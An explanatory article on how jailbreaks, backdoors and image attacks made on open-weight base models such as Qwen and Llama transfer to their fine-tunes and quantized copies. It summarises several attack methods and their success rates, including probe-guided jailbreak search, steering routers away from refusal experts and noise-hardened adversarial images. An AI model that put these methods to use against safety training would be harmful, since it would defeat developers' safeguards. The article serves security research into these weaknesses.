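# Vulnerabilities shared by models derived from the same open-weight base model

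## What does a derivative inherit, and how many models share a base?

An open-weight language model is one whose developer has published its weights, the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model responds to text. Anyone can download the weights, run the model and train it further. Few organisations can afford to train a large model from scratch, so most developers adapt a published one. The model they start from is the base model, and the models they make from it are its derivatives. A base model and all its derivatives, including derivatives of derivatives, form a lineage.

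A derivative starts as a copy of the base model, so it can keep that model's faults along with its abilities. An attacker who finds a fault in the base model may be able to use it against many derivatives. Researchers have studied this for jailbreaks, backdoors and glitch tokens.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a model trained not to write rude limericks might decline a plain request for one but write it when a user asks for it as a pantomime villain's lines. Weaknesses like this can exist without anyone planting them because training to refuse is never complete.

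A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, and usually someone has planted it. A person with access to the training data could teach a translation model to end its translation with the word "marmalade" whenever the source text contains a certain odd phrase, and to work normally otherwise. Ordinary testing would almost never include that phrase, so it would probably miss the backdoor.

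A glitch token is an entry in a model's vocabulary that rarely appeared in the training data and that the model handles erratically. If a user asks the model to repeat the token, it may output an unrelated word.

### What a release contains

Qwen, the model-building team at the Chinese company Alibaba, released its chat model Qwen3-8B as a folder of files on the Hub, the website of the company Hugging Face and the main place where developers share open models. Five of the files hold the weights, about 8 billion of them, and take up nearly all of the folder's 16.4 GB. The other files are tiny, but the weights are useless without them:

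- The configuration, a file of 728 bytes, gives the model's dimensions, such as the number of layers, so that software can put the weights in the right places.
- The tokenizer splits text into tokens, the numbered units that the model reads.
- The chat template wraps each message in markers, so that the model can tell the user's words from its own earlier replies. Software applies the template through the tokenizer, and the two usually travel together.

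Qwen also published Qwen3-8B-Base, the checkpoint (saved set of weights) from before the training that turned the model into a chat assistant. Its weights take up the same 16.4 GB and its vocabulary file the same 2.78 MB, as expected, since such training changes the values of the weights but not the model's structure or vocabulary. Other developers can use either checkpoint as a base model.

Many models are released without their training data. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that the share of Hub downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. A developer who builds on a base model without available training data cannot check what it was trained on.

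### How developers make derivatives

Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. In full fine-tuning every weight can move. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) puts the relation in a formula:

θ(child) = FT(θ(parent), D, c)

Here θ stands for a model's weights, FT for the fine-tuning procedure, D for the new data and c for the procedure's other inputs. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights, and whatever the new data does not alter stays roughly the same.

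LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. For example, a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B (4,096 by 16) and A (16 by 4,096), so the model computes with W + BA. Together, B and A hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as W. The developer can publish only the added matrices, as an adapter that users load on top of the base model. Every inherited weight remains unchanged, although the added matrices can alter or suppress what those weights do.

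In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring rule or a second model grades them, and training shifts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The developer can update all the weights or train LoRA matrices instead. Either way, training starts from the parent's weights, as it does in fine-tuning.

A quantized copy is normally the closest kind of derivative to its parent. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, usually without any training. Four bits allow only 16 values, so software typically divides the weights into groups, picks a scale s for each group, and stores each weight w as the whole number q nearest to w/s. When the model runs, it uses s × q in place of w. hipfire, a project for running models on AMD graphics cards, cut Qwen3-8B from 16.4 GB to 4.1 GB with four-bit weights in groups of 256, and packed a tokenizer and configuration into the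 same file.

Developers also merge models. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) defines a merge as a mathematical combination of several models' weights without additional training. A merged model has more than one parent and can inherit from each.

Fine-tuning, LoRA, reinforcement learning and quantization all keep the base model's tokenizer by default. Developers sometimes add a few tokens or write a new chat template, but they seldom replace the vocabulary, because the weights encode what each token number means. A new tokenizer would change those numbers, and the model would need retraining to relearn much of what they mean.

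Labels on the Hub don't reliably show how a model was derived. According to *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026), the "finetune" label covers full fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and knowledge distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another model's outputs. The Hub page for hipfire's copy of Qwen3-8B lists it as a fine-tune, although it is only a quantization.

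### What the derivative counts measure

In August 2026 Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models on the Hub. Constellation Research quoted that count, along with 82,506 for Google's models and a growth rate for Qwen of roughly 180 to 210 new repositories a day. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's count, in an emailed statement that Rai reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026).

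Some of the gap may arise because the two companies counted models on different platforms. TNW, a technology news site, noted in *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* that Alibaba runs its own distribution platform, ModelScope, which Hugging Face's count excludes. Different counting rules could explain as much of the gap or more. In a March report, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or over 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. Neither Rai nor TNW gives the rule behind Alibaba's figure, so there is no good way to reconcile the two totals, though the lower one has a known source and a stated scope.

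Even the lower total includes many entries that would not usually be called products. Many are the same model converted to a different file format. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a digest of the August report, lists 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for running models, usually quantized, on personal computers. Qwen published only 54 of them. If the 151,448 includes all these conversions, they make up about 19% of it. Adapters are another large group. Across the whole Hub in February 2026, Wei and colleagues found 270,177 adapters, 243,502 fine-tunes and 124,908 quantized models, with some overlap between the categories.

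Some derivatives are abandoned experiments. The user githubear uploaded a fine-tune called *Qwen-2.5-7B-BLOCK-FT* with an empty description, and the Hub showed four downloads in a month. Estimates of how common such models are differ widely. Longpre and colleagues found that 851,000 of the Hub's 1.88 million models passed their filter of 200 downloads, which leaves about 55% below it. A year later, The AI Wire put the share below 200 at 85.6%. On either estimate, the number of derivatives is a poor measure of how many systems people use.

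A stricter count gives a smaller total, but Qwen still leads. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked derivatives of about 1,500 prominent language models, excluding re-uploads in GGUF and similar formats and anything with five or fewer downloads. Qwen's share of new derivatives in this count rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Some spam got through the filter, most visibly in June 2024, but one month of spam cannot explain a two-year rise.

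The Hub cannot show private use. If a company downloads a base model once, fine-tunes it on its own machines and serves the result to millions of people, the Hub will record one download and no derivative. Cursor, which makes a coding editor, trained its commercial Composer 2 model from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The name "Composer 2" does not indicate this origin, so customers would have to find out where the model came from before they could tell whether a fault in Kimi K2.5 affected them.

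The public totals therefore overstate the number of working systems and understate the number of deployments, and nobody outside the companies involved can say by how much.

### A family is not a lineage

A bigger problem with using the 151,448 as a measure of shared weakness, which better record-keeping would not fix, is that the Qwen family contains many lineages. A model family is a set of models that one developer releases under one name. Alibaba says it has released more than 460 open models, and Lambert and Brand count 66 in the Qwen3 series alone. Some of these are chat versions or quantized copies of others. But models of different sizes have weight matrices of different dimensions, so a developer cannot simply load the weights of one into another, and each size normally needs its own training run.

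*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the ancestry of 1.86 million Hub models and treats Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B as the roots of separate trees. It calls each tree a family, which is the opposite of how the word is used here. Successive versions are also recorded separately. Wei and colleagues point out that the Hub has no link from Qwen2 to Qwen3, even though the newer models clearly continue the older ones.

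For inherited weights, the relevant number is derivatives per checkpoint, which is far smaller than the family total. The Hub pages of the two derivatives described above show running counts of 1,966 fine-tunes for Qwen3-8B and 2,625 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Lambert and Brand rank both among the five most downloaded models of their size, yet each count is less than 2% of the Qwen total. The counts include only direct children labeled as fine-tunes, so they miss most adapters and quantized copies and all later generations. If Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has adapters and quantized copies in the same proportions as the Hub at large, it has roughly 7,000 direct derivatives. That is a rough guess, but the true figure would have to be more than twenty times higher for the family total to be a fair substitute.

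Models in one family often share training data, training methods and sometimes a tokenizer, even when they share no weights. If the same attack works on a small Qwen model and a large one, these shared features may be the reason. To show that a weakness was inherited through the weights, a researcher has to compare a base model with its own derivatives, and ideally with unrelated models.

### The shape of the trees

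Most model family trees are broad and shallow. IBM's Granite 3.1, which Laufer and colleagues use as an illustration, had 146 derivatives across five generations. Five fine-tunes and thirteen quantized copies came directly from the base model. Only two of these eighteen, both fine-tunes, had derivatives of their own. Much deeper trees are unusual, though a few reach nearly 40 generations.

The larger network that Wei and colleagues assembled has a similar pattern. It holds 685,139 models, of which 61,386 are base models. Only 29,286 of the rest have both a known parent and at least one derivative, so about one derivative in twenty has derivatives of its own. Developers mostly keep building from the parent after a new derivative appears. A few popular checkpoints account for a very large share of the derivatives, and a fault in one of those would affect many more models than a fault in a typical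 model.

In the same study, Wei and colleagues found that 299,490 models, or 43.7% of the network, belong to a single connected component, meaning that a chain of parent–child links joins any two of them. Two models in the component may still not share an ancestor or any inherited weights. The component includes Qwen1.5-7B, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's older language model BERT, which have separate origins. Models with several parents connect the separate trees. Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B, for instance, has both a Google image model and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct among its parents.

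Brand names can hide a shared lineage or suggest a false one. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by fine-tuning a Qwen checkpoint from Alibaba, another Chinese developer, on text written by DeepSeek's own R1 model. The weights therefore descend from Alibaba's model. Lambert and Brand recorded 24.7 million downloads of the model by May 2026. According to The AI Wire, most American models released in 2026 with more than 100 billion parameters (another word for weights) were also built on Chinese models.

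A derivative can also serve as a base model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, has 2,625 listed fine-tunes and is itself derived from the raw checkpoint Qwen2.5-7B. A fault in the raw checkpoint could reach every model derived from it, including the fine-tunes of the Instruct version. A fault introduced during Alibaba's chat training could reach only the Instruct version and its derivatives. Refusals come mostly from chat training, so for jailbreaks it matters which of the two checkpoints a derivative started from.

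## Do jailbreaks found on a base model work on its fine-tunes?

Many jailbreaks found on a base model also work on its fine-tunes. In the most direct test so far, Tan, Wen and colleagues (*One Leak Away*, 2025) made jailbreak prompts on eight base models and tried them on five fine-tunes of each. With an ordinary automated attack, 9.4% to 39.6% of the prompts worked on both the base model and a fine-tune, depending on the base. With an attack designed to transfer, 62.6% to 89.0% did. But prompts made on an unrelated base model also often worked, so shared weights explain only part of the result.

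### An attacker who has the base but not the target

Tan and colleagues assume an attacker who has downloaded the base model and can inspect everything inside it. The attacker knows that a company has fine-tuned this model but doesn't know what data it used, and can't query the fine-tune or see its outputs while preparing the attack. Security researchers call this no-box access. An attacker with black-box access could query the fine-tune and read its answers, and one with white-box access could also inspect its weights.

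If an attacker develops a jailbreak on the base model, a company that monitors its fine-tune for repeated failed jailbreaks would detect nothing until the finished prompt arrived. The attacker can also try the same prompt on every other fine-tune of that base model, including ones made later.

The most doubtful assumption is that the attacker knows which base model the target came from. Some companies announce it, including the coding companies Replit and Phind, which Tan and colleagues cite as examples, but others don't. Published methods can identify a model's base from its answers with over 90% accuracy, but they need queries, which a strict no-box attacker can't make. In the first version of Tan and colleagues' paper, posted on 14 December 2025, the attacker had black-box access to the fine-tunes. *Misrouter* (2026), which tests a similar attack, also allows queries. Having query access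 is probably more common than not having it, since companies that sell access to a model usually let any customer query it.

### How they measured transfer

The eight base models have 7 to 13 billion parameters. Three are Llama models from Meta, two are Qwen models, and DeepSeek, Google and the Chinese developer Baichuan made one each. All are chat versions already trained to refuse harmful requests, so their fine-tunes could inherit the refusals and any gaps in them. Tan and colleagues made 40 fine-tunes by training each base model separately on each of five public datasets: two of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of school mathematics problems.

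Fine-tuning can make a model refuse less often even when the new data is harmless, and a model that no longer refuses harmful requests will answer them without a jailbreak. To check for this, the researchers also sent plain harmful requests to the base models and the fine-tunes. The models refused nearly all of them, so the successes reported below came from the attack prompts.

Their measure, the transfer success rate (TSR), counts a prompt only if it works on both models:

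TSR = (1/N) × Σ J(base, x) × J(fine-tune, x)

Here N is the number of prompts, the sum runs over every prompt x, and J is 1 if a judge rates the model's answer as harmful compliance and 0 if not. Suppose an attacker makes 100 prompts, 50 of them work on the base model, and 20 of those also work on the fine-tune. The TSR is 20%, although 40% of the prompts that worked on the base model also worked on the fine-tune. A low TSR can therefore mean that prompts transferred badly or that few of them worked on the base model.

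The ordinary attack was Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated search that adds text to a request and repeatedly changes that text to make a compliant answer more likely. GCG does not factor in whether a prompt will transfer. The paper's own attack, Probe-Guided Projection (PGP), also steers the search toward prompts that are likely to transfer. The table shows the results of both attacks on 100 harmful requests, with the TSR averaged over each base model's five fine-tunes.

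| Base model | GCG, success on base | GCG, TSR | PGP, success on base | PGP, TSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 45% | 24.4% | 87% | 69.6% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 24% | 9.4% | 82% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 34% | 12.4% | 96% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek-7B-chat | 43% | 17.2% | 100% | 89.0% |
| Qwen-7B-chat | 48% | 17.8% | 92% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 54% | 30.0% | 100% | 86.2% |
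| Gemma-7B-it | 64% | 24.4% | 100% | 67.2% |
| Baichuan2-7B-Chat | 72% | 39.6% | 99% | 85.6% |
| Average | 48% | 21.9% | 94.5% | 75.9% |

We can roughly estimate how often jailbreaks transfer by dividing each method's average TSR by its average success rate on the base models. About 46% of the GCG prompts that worked on a base model also worked on a fine-tune, compared with about 80% of the PGP prompts. PGP's average TSR is three and a half times GCG's, partly because its successful prompts are more likely to transfer and partly because PGP is twice as effective on the base models.

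When Tan and colleagues ran GCG directly on the fine-tunes, with full access to the weights, it succeeded 50% of the time on average, compared with 48% on the bases. So a fine-tune is about as vulnerable to GCG as its base, but some of its weaknesses are different.

An attacker without PGP could also do better than GCG. AutoDAN, an existing attack that evolves prompts by mutation, had a TSR of 78.6% on DeepSeek's fine-tunes but 2.8% on those of Llama-2-13B-chat. The choice of harmful requests mattered less. PGP's averages for the eight bases ranged from 54.4% to 93.4% on two other standard sets of requests. Black-box access to the target helped somewhat. When PGP could use the target's answers, its TSR on the fine-tunes of Llama-2-7B-chat rose from 66–78% to 75–85%.

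The judge was Llama-2-13B-chat, one of the eight base models, using grading instructions from an earlier benchmark. Two people read 50 answers that the judge had counted as successes, all from one fine-tune of Llama-2-7B-chat. They found specific, usable harmful content in 37 of them. The other 13 were vague, incomplete or buried in role-play, and none was gibberish. If only the 37 count, PGP's TSR on that fine-tune drops from 69% to about 51%. According to *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), weak judges tend to overestimate transfer significantly, so the rates in the table are probably too high. The gap between PGP and GCG is too large to be explained by this overestimation unless the judge was far more lenient toward PGP.

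### Adapters, preference training and quantization

Tan and colleagues repeated the PGP test on other types of derivative models, all built with the same instruction dataset. The average TSR across the eight bases was 75% for full fine-tuning, 77% for LoRA, 76% for eight-bit quantization and 74% for four-bit. With only 100 prompts per model, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

These results are unsurprising, since both methods stay close to the original weights. The LoRA adapters here had only about 0.06% as many parameters as the model.

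Preference training, which in this test meant fine-tuning the model and then applying reinforcement learning, lowered the average TSR to 67%. The TSR fell for all eight bases, by 5 to 13 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Most of the weakness still survived, and the training's penalty for drifting too far from the starting model may have helped preserve it.

A developer can train an adapter specifically to block transfer. *Snare* (2026) tested such adapters on three model families, and attack text made on the base models stopped working once the adapters were added. The 77% figure for LoRA therefore applies to adapters that developers train for ordinary tasks.

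PGP worked on fine-tunes of both small and large models. Its TSR was between 58% and 85% on fine-tunes of three models with 1.1 to 3 billion parameters, and between 52% and 64% on fine-tunes of two 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Tan and colleagues used only LoRA to adapt the Llama models, and they acknowledge that full fine-tuning at that size might give a different result.

The eight main base models date from 2023 and 2024, which is old for this field. The newer models in that group were not safer, since PGP worked better on the fine-tunes of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 than on those of the Llama 2 models and the first Qwen, but this is weak evidence about models two years newer.

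### Can the base model reveal which prompts will transfer?

PGP depends on a finding about the base model's internal states. As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from those numbers. Tan and colleagues made GCG prompts on a base model, recorded the resulting hidden states, and tried the prompts on four of its fine-tunes. They then trained probes to tell the prompts that transferred from those that didn't, and tested the probes' predictions for the fifth fine-tune.

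For Llama-2-7B-chat, the predictions were right at least about 75% of the time from roughly the 15th layer onward. This held even when the fifth fine-tune was the mathematics model and none of the other four had been trained on mathematics. Accuracy also rose in the deeper layers of the other base models. PGP uses the probes to find the direction in which hidden states differ between the two groups of prompts, and favours new prompts that push the base model's hidden state in that direction.

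The transfer probe's 75% accuracy is weak evidence on its own, because Tan and colleagues don't report what share of the test prompts transferred. If the share was 24.4%, which was GCG's TSR on the fine-tunes of Llama-2-7B-chat, a classifier that always answered "won't transfer" would be right about 76% of the time. If half the prompts transferred, it would be right 50% of the time. Tan and colleagues do describe balancing the test set for a related probe, which predicts whether a prompt works on the base model itself.

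The paper has better evidence elsewhere. PGP uses only layers where the probe passed a permutation test, which checks whether a probe does better than it would if the labels were random. An uneven mix of prompts can't produce a pass. Steering also had an effect, raising the TSR on one fine-tune from 56% to 66% when the researchers gave the transfer part of the search four times as much weight. They report no run with that part switched off, so its full contribution could be larger than ten percentage points. The base model's states probably contain a useful signal, but its strength is uncertain.

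To train the probes, an attacker needs some fine-tunes of the base to practise on. In the main tests these surrogates closely resembled the target, since the same team had made them all with the same training settings. That could flatter PGP, and Tan and colleagues ran several checks:

- Against a fine-tune for programming, PGP scored 72% when the surrogates included another programming model and 76% when they didn't.
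- With a single surrogate PGP reached 59% on one target, and with three it reached 67%.
- Changing the target's learning rate and the number of passes through its training data made little difference, though they tried this on only one base.

So the surrogates don't need to share the target's task. But every target was fine-tuned fairly lightly, with a typical run on a 7-billion-parameter model taking about 45 minutes on eight GPUs. These checks don't cover longer training, such as weeks on a company's own data, which could move the weights much further.

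### How much does a shared lineage add?

A prompt that works on both a base model and its fine-tune might exploit something particular to that lineage, or something that most chat models have in common. To distinguish these, Tan and colleagues made prompts on each base model and tried them on fine-tunes of the others. Prompts made on the matching base usually worked best with both GCG and PGP, as earlier researchers had found with image classifiers. With PGP, however, success rates were 62% to 83% for matching pairs and above 60% for many mismatched pairs, so an attacker who guesses the wrong base model may lose little.

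These comparisons are easy to misread because some targets are easier to attack than others. PGP prompts made on Qwen-7B-chat worked better on DeepSeek's fine-tune than on Qwen's own, but this reflects how easy DeepSeek's fine-tunes were to attack rather than a lack of inheritance. AutoDAN succeeded on them every time when it had full access. Results also depend on the source model, and prompts from Llama-2-13B-chat averaged only about 37% success on the fine-tunes of other bases. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found even larger differences among open models: prompt templates from a 70-billion-parameter model worked 92% of the time on an 8-billion-parameter model and 8% of the time on a 20-billion-parameter one. To isolate the effect of lineage, a researcher has to keep the target fixed and change only the source.

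The effect is easier to see with a weaker attack, a version of GCG that Tan and colleagues also ran, which searches on two models at once. They used Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B, another Llama 2 derivative. The resulting prompts worked on 40.2% of attempts against fine-tunes of Llama-2-7B-chat and on at most 21.8% against fine-tunes of any other base. The rate was 0.6% against fine-tunes of Llama-2-13B-chat, which belongs to the same family but has separately trained weights. Llama-2-13B-chat is the hardest of the eight base models to attack with GCG, but prompts made directly on it still worked on 9.4% of attempts against its fine-tunes.

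Attacks can transfer between models in the same family even when the models don't share weights. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. Attack text made with GCG on Qwen3-4B succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on three larger Qwen3 models, but less than 2% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Since the Qwen3 models differ in size, similar training is more likely than inherited weights to explain the transfer.

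Sharing a base model seems to matter most for attacks that are closely fitted to one model, as GCG's are. PGP prompts also work well on unrelated models, so a shared base can improve their success rate less.

### Derivatives that other people made

Fine-tunes made in a laboratory may differ from those that developers publish. In *SRAF*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested published fine-tunes with harmless prompts to detect unauthorised copies of a model. They used GCG to find text that made a base model give one fixed answer, then checked which other models gave the same answer.

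On raw Llama-2-7B, the text worked 78% of the time. On published derivatives the results varied enormously:

| Derivative of Llama-2-7B | Text made on the base alone | Text made for wider transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) version | 80% | 96% |
| Preference-trained (DPO) version | 34% | 82% |
| WizardMath (mathematics) | 30% | 58% |
| Vicuna (conversation) | 14% | 56% |
| ChineseLlama (Chinese) | 8% | 60% |
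| Llama-2-Finance (finance) | 2% | 16% |
| Llemma (mathematics) | 2% | 4% |
| CodeLlama (programming) | 0% | 12% |

Wang and colleagues produced the text in the last column by searching on the base model and a cut-down version of it together, with two chat templates. That raised the average for the six ordinary fine-tunes, the last six rows, from 9% to 34%. The unrelated models they tested averaged 0.3% for the simple text and 3.5% for the improved text. This lineage effect is far clearer than in the jailbreak tests, but the model has to produce one particular answer here, whereas any harmful compliance counts as a successful jailbreak. The low scores for finance and programming show that a prompt can lose nearly all its effect on a real derivative, and that results from light fine-tuning may not carry over to heavily retrained models. Low scores on this stricter task don't show that those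 two models would resist jailbreaks made on Llama-2-7B.

The same study tests whether jailbreaks transfer from a raw checkpoint to the developer's own chat version, which Tan and colleagues do not test because all their base models are chat models. Jailbreak text made on raw Qwen2.5-7B worked 64% of the time on that model and 28% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For Ministral 3, a more recent model from Mistral, the rates were 80% on the raw checkpoint and 24% on the chat version. The improved text worked 72% and 74% of the time on the two chat versions. So a weakness in a raw checkpoint can survive the training that turns it into an assistant.

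In *RouteHijack*, Xu, Belguith and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreaks on published derivatives. Their attack targets mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them to process each token. Refusals depend heavily on certain experts, and the attack adds text that steers the router away from them. Xu and colleagues created this text using one model and used it unchanged on a related model.

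Three of the five targets were fine-tunes for particular purposes. On a how-to-guide version of Qwen1.5-MoE, compliance with harmful requests rose from 18.5% without the attack to 83.3% with it, close to the 87.2% on the source model. On Notux, a preference-trained version of Mistral's Mixtral, it rose from 23.9% to 41.7%, well below the 75.1% on the source model. On a programming version of Qwen1.5-MoE, it rose from 88.9% to 95.9%, which is little evidence of transfer because the model already complied with most harmful requests without the attack. The average over all five targets rose from 27.7% to 61.2%, but the average without the programming model, which rose from 12% to 53%, is a fairer summary.

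The other two targets were Qwen3 models trained by Alibaba, which are siblings of the source model rather than fine-tunes of it. On the original Qwen3-30B-A3B, compliance rose from 6.4% to 57.5%. On a later version that reasons at length before answering, it rose from 0.6% to 27.8%. Xu and colleagues didn't try text from an unrelated model on any of the five targets, so their results can't separate the effect of shared weights from that of a shared design.

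## Why do some attacks carry over while others fail?

An attack is likely to carry over from a base model to a derivative if it works on the base by a wide margin and doesn't depend on details that further training changes. The clearest evidence comes from models that read images, where researchers modified a type of attack that often fails after fine-tuning so that it kept working. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals in general, and models that share no weights can still have the same weaknesses, so either effect can be mistaken for inheritance.

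### Margin and shift

Imagine scoring each prompt on a model so that the score is above zero when the model complies and below zero when it refuses. An attack's margin is how far its score on the base model lies above zero. Fine-tuning changes the weights and so shifts the score, and the attack still works if

margin + shift > 0

The shift is often small because ordinary fine-tuning doesn't move the weights far. Tan and colleagues trained each fine-tune on a single pass through 8,000 to 80,000 examples, with a learning rate (which controls the size of each change to the weights) of 0.00001. When they compared five fine-tunes of Llama-2-7B-chat with the original, they could not identify any layers that had clearly stayed the same. An attack that relies on some layers staying the same, borrowed from image classification, had a TSR of only 1.8% to 11.0%. The five models still processed prompts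 in similar ways, since jailbreaks made on one of them worked at moderate rates on the other four.

An example with invented numbers shows why the margin matters. Suppose the shift varies across fine-tunes, following a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An attack with a margin of 2.0 fails only if the shift is below −2.0, so it works on 97.7% of fine-tunes. An attack with a margin of 0.2 works on 57.9%. Both attacks work on the base model, so an attacker who checked only whether they succeed there couldn't tell which is more likely to carry over.

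Fine-tuning can also shift all the scores in the same direction. Safety training should lower them, and training that weakens refusals should raise them. The table shows how often the fine-tuned model would comply if the average shift were 0, −1 or +1. It includes a plain harmful request, which the base model refuses.

| Prompt (toy case) | Score on base | Average shift 0 | Average shift −1 | Average shift +1 |
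|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack with a large margin | 2.0 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 99.9% |
| Attack with a small margin | 0.2 | 57.9% | 21.2% | 88.5% |
| Plain harmful request | −2.0 | 2.3% | 0.1% | 15.9% |

With an average shift of 0, an attack that works on the base model has at least an even chance of surviving, but real attacks can do worse. *SRAF* reports that attack text made on Llama-2-7B never worked on CodeLlama. A likely reason is that an automated search fits the text to the base model's exact weights, so most changes to those weights make the text fit worse. Even fine-tuning unrelated to safety would then lower a closely fitted attack's score on average.

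*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) found signs of this overfitting in attacks transferred between unrelated models. Attack text of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on Llama 2, the model used to create it, but text of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini. So a high success rate on the source model doesn't guarantee transfer if it comes from fitting the text to that model's quirks.

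### Why image attacks rarely transfer

A vision-language model answers questions about images. It usually has three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, a connector converts them into a form a language model can use, and the language model writes the answer.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 vision-language models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They adjusted the pixels of an image until a model shown that image would comply with many harmful requests. This worked on every model they attacked, but the images had little or no effect on other models, even ones with the same vision encoder or language model. Images made to work on eight models at once worked on all eight and on no others.

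The researchers then looked for transfer between models that were nearly identical. They used Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus to grade how harmful and useful the answers were. With the attack image, the attacked model's answers scored about 87.5%. The results for its close relatives depended on how their training differed:

- Some models had the same starting weights as the attacked model but saw extra training data. The attack raised their scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%.
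- Later checkpoints of the attacked model had made more passes through the same data. The attack weakened as training went on, and after two more passes the score was about 40%, compared with about 30% without the attack.
- One model had the same starting weights but trained its connector separately first. The attack had no effect on it.

Only the later checkpoints descend from the attacked model, so they are the closest match to a base model and its derivatives. Their results fit the margin argument, since the shift should grow as training continues. The failure on the model with a separately trained connector shows that the kind of training matters as well as the amount. A connector starts from random weights, so training it separately may have made it quite different from the attacked model's connector.

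Transfer became strong when Schaeffer and colleagues made images to attack eight close relatives of the target at once. Scores on the target came close to those on the attacked models, except when the target was the model with the separately trained connector, which still resisted. An image that works on all eight relatives can't depend on the details of any one of them, so it is more likely to work on another.

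The study covers one type of attack and doesn't rule out transferable image attacks. It also leaves open why image attacks transfer so much worse than text attacks. One possibility is that an attacker can make tiny changes to thousands of pixels but can only swap whole tokens in a prompt, which would let an image fit one model much more closely.

### Making an image attack survive fine-tuning

An attacker who has only the base model doesn't have eight near-copies of the target. In *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *SRAF*, imitated such copies. At each step of the search, they added fresh random noise to the weights that process the image, so the finished image had to work on many slightly different versions of the model. They also added a text instruction to each harmful request, telling the model to begin its answer with a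 set phrase of agreement.

The attack images were made using two base models, Qwen2-VL-2B and Qwen2-VL-7B, and tested on fine-tunes of each. The main test used models fine-tuned on 3,927 safety examples, which should make them refuse more reliably. The table shows how often each attack succeeded on the 7B model with 520 harmful requests. The plain images come from an ordinary image attack without noise or added text, run with four limits on how much the pixels could change.

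| Parts fine-tuned | Text instruction alone | Plain images | Simulated Ensemble Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the base model) | 15.0% | 85–99% | 99.7% |
| Language model | 2.3% | 41–71% | 93.1% |
| Language model and connector | 1.5% | 43–65% | 92.6% |
| Language model and vision encoder | 1.9% | 0% | 89.2% |
| Everything | 1.9% | 0% | 86.5% |

Plain image attacks failed completely on fine-tunes when fine-tuning had changed the vision encoder. When it hadn't, they still worked 41% to 71% of the time on the 7B model and 24% to 52% of the time on the 2B model. The paper's summary that these attacks rarely transfer is therefore too simple. We would expect this difference from the margin argument, because an image acts on the model through the vision encoder, so changes there should shift the image's score the most.

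The Simulated Ensemble Attack worked in every case. On fine-tunes of the 2B model, its success rate was 96.4% to 99.2%.

### How much does the text instruction explain?

Wang and colleagues counted an attack as a success if the answer contained the set phrase of agreement and none of the phrases on a list of typical refusals. This rule doesn't check whether the rest of the answer is harmful, so an attack would count even if the model opened with the phrase and then wrote something useless.

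The rule can also miss real failures. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned only the language model, on 205,000 general examples. With one set of plain images, 91.0% of the fine-tuned model's responses were not refusals, but the score was just 3.5% because most of those responses lacked the set phrase.

The text instruction asks for the very phrase that the scoring rule looks for. It was also part of the Simulated Ensemble Attack but not of the plain image attack, so the jump from 0% to 86.5% in the last row of the table reflects two changes at once. The researchers also tested each change separately on the fully fine-tuned 7B model:

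| Image | Without the text instruction | With the text instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Made without weight noise | 0% | 1.9% |
| Made with weight noise | 17.7% | 86.5% |

Neither the instruction nor the noise-trained images do much alone. The instruction by itself succeeded only 1.9% of the time, and adding a plain image didn't improve on that. The noise-trained images succeeded 17.7% of the time without the instruction and 86.5% with it. Some of that rise may come from answers that open with the right phrase but contain little harmful content. Measuring how much would require grading the full answers.

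A toxicity test gives some evidence that doesn't depend on the instruction. The researchers showed the fully fine-tuned 7B model an attack image and had it continue 1,225 text prompts chosen to provoke offensive language, without giving it a text instruction. Detoxify, an automated classifier, flagged 49.5% of the continuations as toxic in at least one way, compared with 5.4% without an attack. The rate was even lower with plain images, between 0.9% and 4.3%. A second classifier flagged 58.2% with the attack and 15.1% without it.

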